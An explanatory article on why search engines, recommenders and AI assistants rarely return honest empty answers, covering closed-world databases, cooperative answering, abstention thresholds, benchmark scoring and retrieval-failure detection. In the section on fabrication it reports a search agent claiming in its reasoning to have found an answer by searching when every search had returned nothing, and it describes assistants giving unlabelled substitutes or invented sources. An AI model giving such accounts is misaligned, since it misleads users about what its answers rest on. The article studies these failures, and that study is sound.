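# Honest Empty Answers and Always-Answer Behaviour in Search, Recommendation and AI Assistants

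## What is an honest empty answer, and what do systems give instead?

Some requests to search engines, online shops, recommenders and AI assistants have no good answer. The shop may not stock the product, no reliable web page may cover the subject, or the question may assume something false. An honest empty answer is a truthful reply of "nothing good found" or "I don't know". Always-answer behaviour means returning results or an answer to every query, whatever their quality. Database researchers were writing about the difference in the 1970s, and much of their analysis still applies to current systems.

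Suppose a visitor to Eastmere, an invented town, searches three systems for a gluten-free bakery that opens on Sundays, and none of them has a record of one. A database-backed business directory with tick-box filters shows zero entries. A ranked search engine returns a page of links, first to a gluten-free bakery in the next town, then to an Eastmere bakery that closes on Sundays. An AI assistant might reply that it knows of no such place, or it might give a plausible shop name, street and opening hours with no source.

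AI assistants run on language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. A model by itself answers from what it learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system first fetches passages and the model answers from them. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) studies the search agent, a language model that calls a search tool, reads the results and then either searches again or answers. Both RAG and search agents depend on what the search system returns, even when it holds nothing useful.

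### Five meanings of an empty result

The directory could have returned zero results for several reasons. There may be no such bakery in Eastmere, or one may have opened last month and not yet be listed. The bakery may also be listed but missed by the search, because its owner wrote "coeliac-friendly" and the filter matches only "gluten-free". A query can also rest on a false premise, as when someone asks what time the Mill Street bakery opens on Sundays and Mill Street has no bakery. Some questions have no answer anywhere, such as which Eastmere bakery will still be trading in ten years.

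The visitor's best next step differs in each case. If no such bakery exists, she should stop looking. If the directory has a gap, another directory may help. If the search missed the entry, rewording the search in the same directory will work. If the question rests on a false premise, rewording won't help, and somebody has to correct the premise. A bare zero looks the same to her in all these cases, and the system often can't tell them apart either.

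Research on AI assistants usually sorts such cases by the type of question. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, a benchmark with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, distinguish six situations in which a model should hold back:

- the question has no documented, agreed answer;
- it rests on a false premise;
- it concerns events after the model's training, so that what the model learned may be out of date;
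- the answer depends on personal viewpoint;
- the context lacks a detail that the answer needs;
- the asker's intention is unclear.

They add that the list is not exhaustive and that its categories overlap. It also has little room for the gap in the directory or the missed entry, because those are facts about a collection and a search method. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) similarly objects that benchmarks of this kind use the same categories for every model, even though the reason a particular model cannot answer may lie in that model. It therefore makes sense to call a question unanswerable for a system whose available sources cannot answer it. The bakery question is unanswerable for a directory with a gap, even though anyone who lives on the right street could answer it.

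### The closed-world assumption

Many databases treat anything they have no entry for as nonexistent. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977; published as a book chapter in 1978) called this rule the closed-world assumption. Under it, if the system cannprove a simple positive fact from the database, it treats that fact as false. In Reiter's example, an airline database has no entry in which Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, so one concludes that the flight does not connect them.

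A second example in the same paper shows why such a rule is useful. A database lists four teachers (a, b, c and d) and three students (A, B and C), and records that a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. A user asks which teachers do not teach B. Under the open-world assumption, which counts only what the database can prove, the answer is the empty set, because the database has no record that any teacher does not teach B. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer is c and d, as a person would expect. To get such answers under the open-world assumption, someone would have to enter all eight negative facts (twelve possible pairs minus the four recorded ones), and in larger databases the negative facts far outnumber the positive ones.

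Reiter stated explicitly that the rule requires a database with no gaps in what it covers. If its keepers do not know whether a teaches C, they must not leave the pair out and let the system infer a "no". Partial knowledge can also produce a contradiction. Suppose the Eastmere directory records that one of two bakeries opens on Sundays, but not which one. The system cannot prove that either particular bakery opens, so the rule denies both, which contradicts the directory. Plain lists of facts do not produce this contradiction.

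An airline can meet the condition for its own flights, and a shop can come close for its own stock, but nobody can meet it for the web. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) surveys large collections of facts, such as Wikidata, that people and programs have gathered from web sources. These collections have gaps because their sources have gaps, some sources are out of reach, extraction programs overlook statements, and human editors run out of time. The survey's running example is a small record on Marie Curie. When asked whether she was an Australian citizen, a closed-world system returns "no" and an open-world system returns "unknown". The "no" is correct here, but the record also omits her Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so a closed-world system would wrongly deny that she won it.

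Razniewski and colleagues point out that the open-world assumption has its own drawback, because it never allows a system to answer "no" to any question. They propose marking the parts of a collection that are complete. For a given selection, such as all winners of the physics Nobel, they define recall as the number of matching statements in the collection divided by the number in an ideal collection that holds every true one. The selection is complete when recall equals 1. The denominator can come from text. If a reliable page gives the total number of laureates and the collection lists that many, the system can answer "no" when asked whether someone missing from the list won that prize. An ordinary web search has no such guarantee of completeness, so an empty result justifies saying only "I found nothing", not "there is none".

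### Why ranked search does not come up empty

The directory at least returned zero results. The search engine did not, because of how it works. Suppose a collection has five documents, the query terms are *gluten-free*, *bakery*, *Eastmere* and *Sunday*, and each document's score is the number of query terms it contains. Real engines use finer scores, but the same argument applies.

| Document | Query terms present | Score |
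|---|---|---|
| A. Bakery in Eastmere, open Monday to Saturday | bakery, Eastmere | 2 |
| B. Gluten-free bakery in Northmere, open Sunday | gluten-free, bakery, Sunday | 3 |
| C. Sunday market in Eastmere | Eastmere, Sunday | 2 |
| D. Gluten-free bread recipe | gluten-free | 1 |
| E. Northmere bus timetable | none | 0 |

Exact matching checks whether each document contains all four terms and returns the ones that do. None of the five documents does, so the result is the empty set.

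Top-k retrieval returns the k best-scoring items however low their scores, and never tests whether an item is relevant enough to return. With k = 3, the system scores the five documents, sorts them from highest to lowest and returns the first three, which are B, A and C. The top result is a bakery in the wrong town. If we delete A, B and C and run the query again, the system returns the bread recipe and the bus timetable, because they are the only documents left. In general, the list has min(k, N) items, where N is the size of the collection. The scores determine the order of the list but not its length, so only an empty collection gives an empty list.

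In practice, many keyword engines consider only documents that share at least one word with the query, which would exclude the bus timetable. A 2009 column in UXmatters, a magazine on interface design, shows a Google page for a random string of letters, with a message that the search matched no documents. Engines that compare texts by meaning, as lists of numbers, lack this filter, since every document lies at some distance from every query. They could return empty lists if they used a relevance threshold, a score below which the system does not show an item, provided that someone can find a score that separates good results from bad ones.

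The consequence is worse for an AI assistant than for a person, who can see "Northmere" on the page and move on. Chandradevan and colleagues tested several hundred questions on an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, hiding the passages that contained each question's answer. The search tool still returned its usual three or five passages per query. Because a failed search returns as many passages as a successful one, the model can identify a miss only from the text of the passages.

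### CO-OP and the correction of false premises

An empty set can be a correct answer and still mislead. Kaplan's *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (1978) illustrates this with an imagined exchange between a student and a typical database system of the time. The student asks who got an F in the course CIS500 in spring 1977, and the system returns the empty set. The student then asks whether anyone failed, how many people passed, and whether the course was given that spring, and the system answers "no", "zero" and "no". All four replies are true, but after the first one the student may well believe that everybody passed. Kaplan called this behaviour "stonewalling".

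Kaplan's analysis starts from what a question reveals about the asker's beliefs. "Did Sandy pass the prelims?" has two direct answers, and "yes" implies that Sandy took the exams. Someone who believed that Sandy never took them would already know that the answer is "no" and would have no reason to ask. So the question is evidence that the asker believes Sandy took them. Kaplan calls a proposition a presumption of the question if all but one of the direct answers imply it. If the presumption is false, a bare "no" tacitly confirms it.

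Kaplan built a system, CO-OP, that could find such false presumptions without general knowledge about the world. CO-OP turned an English question into a graph. "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" becomes a chain of four sets (students, Fs, courses, Linguistics), with each set linked to the next. The asker presumes that every connected piece of this graph has something in it, for example that there are Linguistics courses and that some students got Fs. A chain of four sets has nine connected pieces smaller than the whole. If the full query came back empty, CO-OP ran each piece as its own query and looked for the smallest that also came back empty. In a database with no linguistics courses, it replied "I don't know of any linguistics courses", where an ordinary system would have returned "None". The same check on the CIS500 question would reveal the missing course at the first step.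 Queries that succeeded needed no extra work, because the check ran only after a failure.

Kaplan tried CO-OP on a working database of the National Center for Atmospheric Research and wrote about the work again in a journal article, *Cooperative Responses from a Portable Natural Language Query System* (Kaplan, 1982). In the 1978 sample session, a user asks who sponsors active projects in mass storage, and CO-OP replies that it does not know of any projects in mass storage. Later the user asks what NASA Headquarters sponsors in numerical methods. This time the system detects no false presumption, so it replies that it does not know of anything, then lists everything NASA Headquarters does sponsor. The phrase "I don't know of any" was a good choice because it describes only the database's contents and so stays true even if the database has gaps.

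The method corrects a false presumption only when it leaves the result empty. In the same session, the user asks for *the* contact at Nasa Headquarters, presuming there is only one. The database holds one contact per project, and CO-OP prints them all without comment. *An Overview of Cooperative Answering* (Gaasterland, Godfrey and Minker, 1992) describes later extensions of the approach, in which systems consult a database's fixed rules as well as its current contents. If a user asks which professors take a certain course, such a system can reply that professors teach courses and students take them. Unlike a bare "none", this tells the user that the query will fail next year too.

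### The range of responses

When a query has no good answer, a system can return an empty answer, with or without an explanation, or respond in at least five other ways. The examples below show each response to the bakery query.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain empty answer | "No results found." |
| Explained empty answer | "We list six bakeries in Eastmere. None of them has Sunday hours." |
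| Labelled near-match | "Nothing in Eastmere. The closest match is in Northmere." |
| Clarifying question | "Do you need a gluten-free kitchen, or just gluten-free items on the menu?" |
| Hedged answer | "The Mill Street bakery may open on Sundays, but I could not confirm it." |
| Unlabelled substitute | The Northmere bakery at the top of the list, with no remark |
| Fabrication | "According to its website, the bakery opens at nine", when the assistant opened no website |

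We can judge which of these are honest by a standard that research on cooperative databases took from the philosopher Paul Grice. Under his maxim of quality, speakers should not assert what they believe is false or lack evidence for. Gaasterland and colleagues report that the computer scientist Aravind Joshi extended the maxim, so that speakers should also avoid anything that may *imply* to the listener something they believe is false. The extension matters for search because a list of weak results can lead readers to think the engine found what they wanted, even if every line is accurate.

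By this standard, a plain empty answer is honest if it states only what the search established. Any system can truthfully say "No results found" when its search returns nothing, but only one with complete records can say "no such bakery exists". The reader must also be able to recognise the message. The UXmatters column shows a results page from Morningstar, a financial information site, where the only sign of failure was "1-0 of 0" in a black bar. An explained empty answer adds a reason, which must also be true. One message from Chandradevan and colleagues' search tool states that the search found no reliable results and that the index may not contain the information. The "may" is accurate because the tool cannot always tell whether the information is absent from the index or the search missed it.

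A near-match is honest if it is labelled as one. CO-OP listed other Nasa projects after stating clearly that the requested ones were missing. A clarifying question is honest if some reply to it would let the system give a better answer. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of an owner whose dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give. The dose depends on the dog's weight, so the right response is to ask for it. If no reply would let the system help, the question only delays telling the user that it has nothing to offer.

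Hedged answers are harder to classify. A hedge is honest when it matches the evidence, but it tells the reader nothing when the system attaches the same caution to everything. Researchers disagree on whether a hedged answer counts as abstention, which means declining to answer because the evidence is too weak. Kirichenko and colleagues count responses that communicate uncertainty or caveats as abstentions. The grading instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) exclude responses that give caveats but then go on to answer or search, although a later line describes non-abstentions as answers without caveats. A reply like the Mill Street one could get opposite grades in the two studies, so their abstention rates are not directly comparable.

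The unlabelled substitute fails Joshi's test even though it may contain no false sentence. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) helps explain this by describing a model that answers without sufficient knowledge as, in effect, answering a different question from the one the user asked. The Northmere bakery is a fine answer to "where is there a gluten-free bakery that opens on Sundays?", but the system has dropped a condition without telling the user. She can often spot the swap on a results page, but has much less to go on when an assistant answers in a fluent paragraph.

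Fabrication means stating as found or known something that no source or tool returned. Chandradevan and colleagues quote a clear example from Search-R1, an openly available search agent. After its search tool had reported four times in a row that it found nothing reliable, the model wrote in its reasoning, "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius." This is true in *Hamlet*, but the model made up the claim that it had found this out by searching. Such a claim misleads users who rely on the answer being supported by a search, even when the answer is correct.

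Abstention also differs from a policy refusal. Kirichenko and colleagues study questions that nobody can answer definitively with the information at hand, and they distinguish these from refusals for reasons of policy, safety or copyright. A practical test is whether better evidence would change the response. If the visitor asks for the baker's home address, an assistant may decline even though it has the address, and more evidence would not change that. The honest reply is that it will not give out the address, since "I found nothing" would be false. The reverse error is to cite a policy when the system has no answer, which leads the user to believe that the information exists and is being withheld. The literature does not always make this distinction. Chandradevan and colleagues call it a "refusal" when a search tool reports that it found nothing, although no policy is involved.

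## When is returning nothing better than returning a weak result?

Returning nothing is better when the expected harm from a wrong result outweighs the expected benefit from a right one. The system should therefore return a result only when the probability that it is good exceeds a threshold, which depends on how the harm of a bad result compares with the benefit of a good one. Applying this rule is harder than deriving it, because the system needs a sound estimate of that probability and somebody has to decide how harmful a bad result is.

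### The threshold for a single answer

Suppose a system has one candidate answer with a chance p of being right. It scores 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. If it answers, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × L

If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores 0, then an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − L(1 − p). Answering therefore scores better on average than abstaining only when p exceeds L/(1 + L). A tester can also choose a threshold t first and set L = t/(1 − t). The expected score is then (p − t)/(1 − t), which is above 0 only when p exceeds t.

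Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that AI tests state the confidence threshold t and the penalty for a wrong answer in their instructions. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. (Their preprint gives 2 in one place, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.) An answer with a 0.6 chance of being right then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, and one with a 0.9 chance scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6. So the system should hold back the first answer, even though it is more likely right than wrong. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 for a threshold of 0.9. Most AI benchmarks have no penalty for wrong answers, so the threshold is 0 and any guess is worth making.

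The same arithmetic applies to exams that deduct marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues list several past and present examples, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. If a question has five options and a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, the threshold is 0.2, which is the chance that a blind guess is right. Blind guessing therefore gains nothing on average, but a student who can rule out one option gains on average by guessing.

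Scoring an empty answer as 0 is only a convention. If a right answer is worth R, a wrong one W and an empty one A, the threshold for answering is (A − W)/(R − W). With R = 1, W = −3 and A = 0, this is 0.75 again. But an empty answer can help the user, as the directory message does by listing six Eastmere bakeries and adding that none has Sunday hours. If that message is worth 0.4 points, the threshold rises to 3.4/4 = 0.85. A system with informative empty answers should therefore give them more often than a system that can only print "No results found".

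### Chow's reject option and the risk-coverage curve

The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970) derived it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* for programs that assign each input to a class but can reject an input, leaving it unclassified. As Franc, Průša and Voráček (2023) summarise the model in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, misclassification and rejection each carry a penalty, and the best program rejects an input when the expected penalty for classifying it exceeds the penalty for rejecting it. If the penalty is 1 for an error and d for a rejection, the expected penalty for classifying is 1 − p, so the program should reject when p is below 1 − d. A rejection penalty of 0.25 gives the threshold of 0.75 from the example above.

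Chow also studied how the error rate changes with the rejection rate. Researchers now often plot this trade-off as a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of queries the system answers, and risk is the average loss on those queries. In the simplest case, risk is the share of answers that are wrong, or one minus selective accuracy.

Suppose an assistant receives 100 questions. Its best answer has a 0.95 chance of being right on 40 of them, 0.8 on 30, 0.5 on 20 and 0.1 on the last 10. It can answer only the first group, the first two, the first three, or all four.

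| Coverage | Expected right | Expected wrong | Risk | Score at penalty 3 | Score at penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38 | 2 | 5% | 32 | 20 |
| 70% | 62 | 8 | 11% | 38 | −10 |
| 90% | 72 | 18 | 20% | 18 | −90 |
| 100% | 73 | 27 | 27% | −8 | −170 |

The coverage and risk columns give the points of the curve, which depend on the assistant and the questions. The penalty determines which point is best. With no penalty, the assistant should answer everything, because it still gets one of the last ten questions right. It should stop at 70% coverage if the penalty is 3, and at 40% if the penalty is 9.

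Some operators would rather choose the coverage than the penalty for abstaining. In *Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank*, Ferrara, Pugnana and colleagues (2026) argue that it is very hard in practice to say how bad an abstention is compared with an error. Under bounded abstention, the operator sets a minimum coverage and the system minimises errors within that limit. The best strategy is again a threshold, set to give the required coverage.

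A fixed quota works well when a person with limited time handles whatever the system leaves out. A quota suits empty answers less well, because the operator cannot choose how many queries have no good answer. In the example, a minimum coverage of 90% would force the assistant to answer 20 questions that it is as likely to get wrong as right.

### The threshold for a list

For a list, the system can make the same decision about each item. Suppose a useful item gives the user a benefit g and a useless one wastes attention worth c. An item with a chance p of being useful is worth p × g − (1 − p) × c on average, which is positive only when p exceeds c/(g + c). With g = 1 and c = 0.25, the threshold is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. This is lower than the single-answer threshold in the earlier example because skipping a useless link does little harm compared with believing a wrong answer.

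The search engine returned three results for the gluten-free bakery in Eastmere. Suppose the visitor has a 0.3 chance of finding the Northmere bakery useful, a 0.1 chance for the Eastmere bakery that closes on Sundays, and a 0.05 chance for the Sunday market. The results are then worth +0.125, −0.125 and −0.1875 respectively. Showing all three is worth −0.1875, which is worse than showing none, while showing only the Northmere bakery is worth +0.125. If the Northmere bakery's chance were 0.15, all three results would have negative value and the honest list would be empty.

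Under this rule, the length of the list depends on the query, whereas top-k retrieval fixes it in advance. *Thresholding a Ranked List* likewise treats choosing how many results to show as equivalent to choosing a threshold.

Organisers of search evaluations have used this rule for decades. In the filtering track of TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), documents arrived one at a time and a system had to decide immediately whether to send each one to the user. *The TREC-8 Filtering Track Final Report* explains that systems were scored only on the documents they sent, gaining points for relevant ones and losing points for the rest. NIST's *Filtering Track* slides for a later round give 2 points for a relevant document and −1 for an irrelevant one, and state that this is equivalent to retrieving a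 document when its chance of being relevant exceeds 0.33. Under that scoring, a system that sent nothing scored 0, which was better than sending more than two irrelevant documents for each relevant one.

### When items depend on one another

The list rule assumes that each item's value does not depend on the other items on the page, so the values can be added together. This assumption fails in several common cases.

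A result's value can depend on what else is in the list. If two pages describe the same bakery, the second takes attention and adds nothing once the visitor has read the first, even if both pass the threshold. One result can also make another useful. A bus timetable for Northmere doesn't help someone looking for a bakery in Eastmere unless the list also includes a bakery in Northmere.

A threshold can also wrongly exclude useful results when a query is ambiguous. Suppose 85% of people who search for "mercury" want the planet and 15% want the metal. A page on the metal has a 0.15 chance of being useful, so a threshold of 0.2 excludes it. But if the first result is a good page on the planet, most people who wanted the planet will stop there. The people who read on mainly want the metal, so a page on the metal is very likely to be useful to them as the second result. The system should apply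 the threshold to the chance that a result is useful to the people still reading when they reach it.

The value of the empty page matters too. The Northmere bakery was worth 0.125 compared with an empty page worth 0. If a page explaining that Eastmere has no match is worth 0.2, because it saves the visitor from rewording her query, then the explanation alone is worth more than the bakery alone. A page with both may be worth more than either, which is the argument for showing a near-match and labelling it as one. So a designer should compare whole pages and use the item-by-item rule as a first approximation.

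### Abstaining on the order of results

Ferrara and colleagues apply abstention to ranking with a method called BALToR, which abstains on pairs of items and never on a whole query. It uses the scores from a trained ranking model to estimate the chances that the first item in a pair is better, that the second is better and that the two are tied. The risk of ordering the pair is one minus the largest of these chances. BALToR then uses a separate set of examples to set a risk threshold that the required share of pairs falls below, and leaves the riskier pairs to a person or another model.

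The method was tested on four standard ranking datasets at target coverages from 99% down to 70%. As coverage fell, the system ordered a larger share of the remaining pairs correctly when it measured risk by its top estimate or by the gap between its top two estimates. When it skipped pairs at random, accuracy stayed flat. The method sets a threshold for an existing ranking model. The paper leaves training the model and its abstention rule together for future work.

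To decide whether to return anything, a system needs an estimate of how useful each item is on its own. BALToR does not determine when to return an empty list, because uncertainty about how to order two items is different from uncertainty about whether either is any good. A ranking model may place a gluten-free bread recipe above a bus timetable with full confidence, although neither helps a visitor find a bakery. It may also have low confidence about which of two excellent bakeries to rank first, in which case the system should show both.

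### How tests score an empty answer

Developers tune systems to the tests they use, so a system is more likely to learn to return nothing if the tests include queries for which that is the right response. In the 2001 TREC question-answering track, systems had to answer questions from a fixed collection of documents. According to NIST's *Main Task* page, 49 of the 492 questions left after the organisers removed eight had no known answer in the collection, and the correct response to these was "NIL". A system could therefore lose at most a tenth of the marks by never returning NIL.

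According to NIST's *Question Source* slide, the organisers labelled a question as having no known answer when the human assessor had found none and no competing system had returned a correct one with supporting text. A question with this label could therefore still have an answer that nobody found.

SQuAD 2.0, which Pranav Rajpurkar, Robin Jia and Percy Liang introduced in 2018, tests the same skill on single Wikipedia paragraphs. A system reads a paragraph and either picks out the answer to a question or abstains. Paid workers wrote more than 50,000 unanswerable questions that resemble answerable ones, and a system gets credit on these only if it abstains.

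Both tests reward a system for detecting that the text has no answer, but neither deducts points for a wrong guess. Suppose a system estimates a 30% chance that the text has no answer, a 35% chance that its best candidate is right, and a 35% chance that some other candidate is right. If a correct response earns one point and anything else earns none, the system scores best on average by giving its best candidate, which has a 65% chance of being wrong. "NIL" means "the collection has no answer", not "I can't tell", and neither test gives credit for the second.

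Peñas and Rodrigo (2011), in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response*, proposed a measure, c@1, that gives partial credit for unanswered questions. If a test has n questions, of which a system answers R correctly and leaves U unanswered, then

c@1 = (R + U × R/n) / n

For each unanswered question, the system gets partial credit equal to the fraction of all questions it answered correctly. With 100 questions, 60 right, 20 wrong and 20 unanswered, the score is (60 + 20 × 0.6)/100 = 0.72. If the system had answered those last 20 questions incorrectly, it would have scored 0.60. A system that answers nothing scores 0 because the credit for each unanswered question is also 0.

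The formula also implies a threshold for answering. One more answer raises the expected score only if its chance of being right exceeds R/(n + U − 1), which is 60/119, or about 0.5, in the example. For a weaker system with 30 right answers and 20 unanswered, the threshold is about 0.25. The threshold therefore depends on how well the system does on the rest of the test rather than on how much harm a wrong answer causes. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the system that scored 0.72 would get 60 − 3 × 20 = 0 points, the same as a system that answered nothing.

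Measures for ranked lists have a more basic problem with empty answers. The most widely used is probably normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). To compute it, a tester grades each result for relevance, divides each grade by a number that grows with the result's position in the list, and adds up the quotients. The tester then divides this total by the total for the best possible list. When the collection has no relevant document, both totals are 0, and 0/0 is undefined. The tester can set the score to 0 or 1 by convention, but then every system gets the same score on that query, whether it returned ten useless pages or none. Testers therefore tend to drop such queries, so the test doesn't measure how a system behaves when no good result exists.

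Even on the remaining queries, a system gains nothing under nDCG by stopping early. If the only relevant document comes first, the score is 1, with or without nine useless results after it. But if a relevant result adds g = 1 and each useless one subtracts c = 0.25, the relevant result alone is worth 1, while the list of ten is worth 1 − 9 × 0.25 = −1.25.

The filtering track's points system avoids both faults because it gives an empty list a defined score and subtracts points for each useless item. NIST lists three drawbacks: suitable point values are hard to choose, the highest possible score varies with the number of relevant documents, and one very bad topic can dominate the average over all topics. The organisers limited the last effect by setting a lowest possible score for each topic. They also used a second measure, the number of relevant documents retrieved divided by either the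 number retrieved or a fixed minimum, whichever was larger. This measure pushed systems towards longer lists, since with a minimum of 50, a system that returned ten documents, all relevant, would score only 0.2.

### Who sets the penalty, and whose costs count

A confidence threshold for answering is only as good as the estimate of harm it is based on. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the likely real-world harm, but consider this impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. The journal version of their paper contrasts inventing a meaning for an acronym with inventing a capacity limit for a lift, which could injure people. Some testers give +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, which applies the same threshold of 0.5 to both cases.

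Kalai and colleagues propose announcing the penalty for wrong answers before a test, even if the figure is somewhat arbitrary or random. A model can then adjust to each penalty, and testers can check whether it does. This works less well outside tests, because users rarely say how sure they want an assistant to be. Training can also fix the penalty without the user's knowledge. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), existing methods that reward right answers, penalise errors and allow abstention build in one attitude to risk, which the resulting models cannot adapt to different users.

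The parties affected by a result may also want different thresholds. For the visitor in the earlier example, c was 0.25 and the threshold 0.2. Suppose the operator also gains 1 from a useful result but loses only 0.02 from a useless one, because few visitors leave over a single bad link. The operator's threshold is then 0.02/1.02, or about 0.02, so it will show items that the visitor would be better off without. If the operator earns something even from clicks on useless results, its c may be negative, and it then gains on average from showing any item, whatever the item's chance of being useful.

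Effects on third parties can raise or lower the threshold. A wrong claim that a bakery opens on Sundays sends customers to a locked door and leaves the owner to deal with complaints. If that adds 1 to the penalty for an error, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 1.25/2.25, or about 0.56. A high threshold, however, hurts bakeries that do open on Sundays but that the system omits because its evidence is weak. The formula can include all these harms, but somebody must first decide whose to count.

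### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule also assumes that the system's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers it rates at 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. If only 60% of them are right and the penalty is 3, the system loses an average of 0.6 points per answer instead of gaining 0.6. If it rates answers at 0.6 when their true chance is 0.9, it refuses when it should answer, and each false refusal gives up an average gain of 0.6 points.

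Recent AI models were very overconfident in this way. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports a test of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions, with the scoring rule stated in each prompt. The models abstained more often when the stated threshold was higher, but at penalties of 3 and 9 for wrong answers, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. Newer models may do better than these, which date from 2025, but the result shows that stating the rule is not enough to make a model follow it well.

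Miscalibration does less harm if the system still orders its answers correctly. If all its probabilities are too high but the better answers still get the higher ones, the risk-coverage curve is unaffected, and the operator can correct the threshold after checking a sample of answers. If the order is wrong, no threshold will fix it. Meeting a coverage target doesn't show that a system abstains on the right cases. Ferrara and colleagues measured risk by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability evenly over the options. With one of their two ways of turning scores into probabilities, the system met its coverage target closely but ordered the remaining pairs less accurately than if it had skipped pairs at random.

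Large collections make calibration harder. Suppose one useless passage in a million gets a probability above the threshold. In an index of 21 million passages, like the one Chandradevan and colleagues used, about 21 useless passages would still pass on an average query. When the index has no good passage, every result that passes is an error. An estimate that looks accurate on ordinary results can therefore fail on the queries that should get an empty answer.

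## How can a search system tell that it has found nothing good?

Checking the scores that a search system already gives its results takes less computation than any other way of detecting a failed search. But a single score is poor evidence, because an excellent result for one query can have the same score as a worthless result for another. Better detectors compare the scores within a list, or use a second model to compare the text of the results with the query.

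### Why one threshold does not fit every query

BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, gives a page points for each query word it contains. A word is worth more points if it is rare in the collection and if the page repeats it, although each repetition adds less than the last. Totals therefore tend to be higher for longer queries and for queries with rarer words.

Suppose a user types "gluten-free bakery" and the five best pages score 12, 7, 6, 5 and 5. The highest possible score for these two words is 14, and the first page describes a gluten-free bakery. Another user types eight words, "gluten-free bakery Eastmere Sunday morning parking wheelchair access", and the five best pages score 12, 11.6, 11.5, 11.3 and 11.1. The highest possible score for this query is 50, and each page matches only two or three of the words. A relevance threshold of 10 returns one good page for the first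 query and five useless ones for the second. Any threshold high enough to remove all the useless pages also removes the good one. Dividing each score by the highest possible score would distinguish these two lists, but it would not help with a page that matches seven of the eight words and describes a bakery in Northmere instead of Eastmere.

Cosine similarity has a fixed scale, so it looks easier to threshold. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is

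a · b / (|a| × |b|)

which lies between −1 and 1. In many models, however, the vectors of all texts point in roughly similar directions, so even unrelated texts score well above 0. In an invented model of this kind, the Eastmere query might score 0.71 against a bus timetable and 0.86 against the gluten-free bakery in the wrong town. The right bakery might score only 0.84, because its owner wrote "coeliac-friendly".

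Fixed thresholds are nevertheless common. *The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) notes that LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used toolkits for building RAG systems, filter passages this way. *Your Retriever Already Knows* (Veselý, Průšek and Franc, 2026) tested the top similarity score on documents from the Czech nuclear regulator, using some queries on topics that the documents do not cover at all. Performance was measured by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable query scores higher than a randomly chosen query on a missing topic. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The top score reached 0.489, no better than chance.

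### Clarity, NQC and WIG

Query performance prediction means estimating how well a search went without anyone judging the results. Its methods predate RAG, and three are still standard baselines.

The Clarity score measures how far the language of the results differs from the language of the whole collection. Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft (2002), in *Predicting Query Performance*, first estimate how common each word is in the documents that match the query, giving more weight to documents whose wording makes the query more likely. Call this P(w|Q) for a word w, and call the word's frequency in the collection P(w|C). Then

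Clarity = Σ P(w|Q) × log₂( P(w|Q) / P(w|C) )

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A word that makes up 8% of the results' language and 1% of the collection's adds 0.08 × log₂ 8 = 0.24 bits. A word that is equally common in both adds nothing. In their example, a query about predicted changes in the prime lending rate scored 2.85 bits, with the largest contribution from "bank", a word that the query does not contain. The vague query "What adjustments should be made once federal action occurs?" scored 0.37.

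Cronen-Townsend and colleagues compared Clarity with average precision, which is high when the relevant documents come near the top of the list. The rank correlation was between 0.37 and 0.58 on several TREC collections, where 1 would mean that both measures put the queries in the same order. Clarity is therefore a useful signal, but too weak to decide individual cases. It also cannot detect when results are coherent but about the wrong subject. One query for news on the telephone company MCI read "Multiport Communications Interface", apparently because a program had expanded the acronym wrongly. It had high Clarity and an average precision of zero. Clarity can also be low when some of the results are good. A football fan who types "World Cup" into a collection full of chess news gets articles on both, which lowers the score even if some of the football articles are excellent. *Did We Get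 It Right?* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) cites later experiments in which Clarity and similar measures proved ineffective for web-scale search engines.

Normalised query commitment (NQC) uses only the scores. Shtok, Kurland and colleagues, in *Predicting query performance by query-drift estimation*, argued that for engines that match surface wording, the spread of the top scores indicates how far other topics have taken over the list. A small spread suggests that they have. The formula is

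NQC = standard deviation of the top k scores / |s(C)|

where s(C) is the score that the whole collection would get if it were one long document. Dividing by s(C) makes queries more comparable.

Weighted information gain (WIG), which Zhou and Croft introduced in 2007, measures how far the top results beat that same collection score:

WIG = (mean of the top k scores − s(C)) / √n

where n is the number of words in the query. If the collection scores one point per query word, the two invented BM25 lists give these values:

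| | "gluten-free bakery" | Eight-word Eastmere query |
|---|---|---|
| Top score | 12 | 12 |
| Mean of the top five | 7 | 11.5 |
| Standard deviation | 2.61 | 0.30 |
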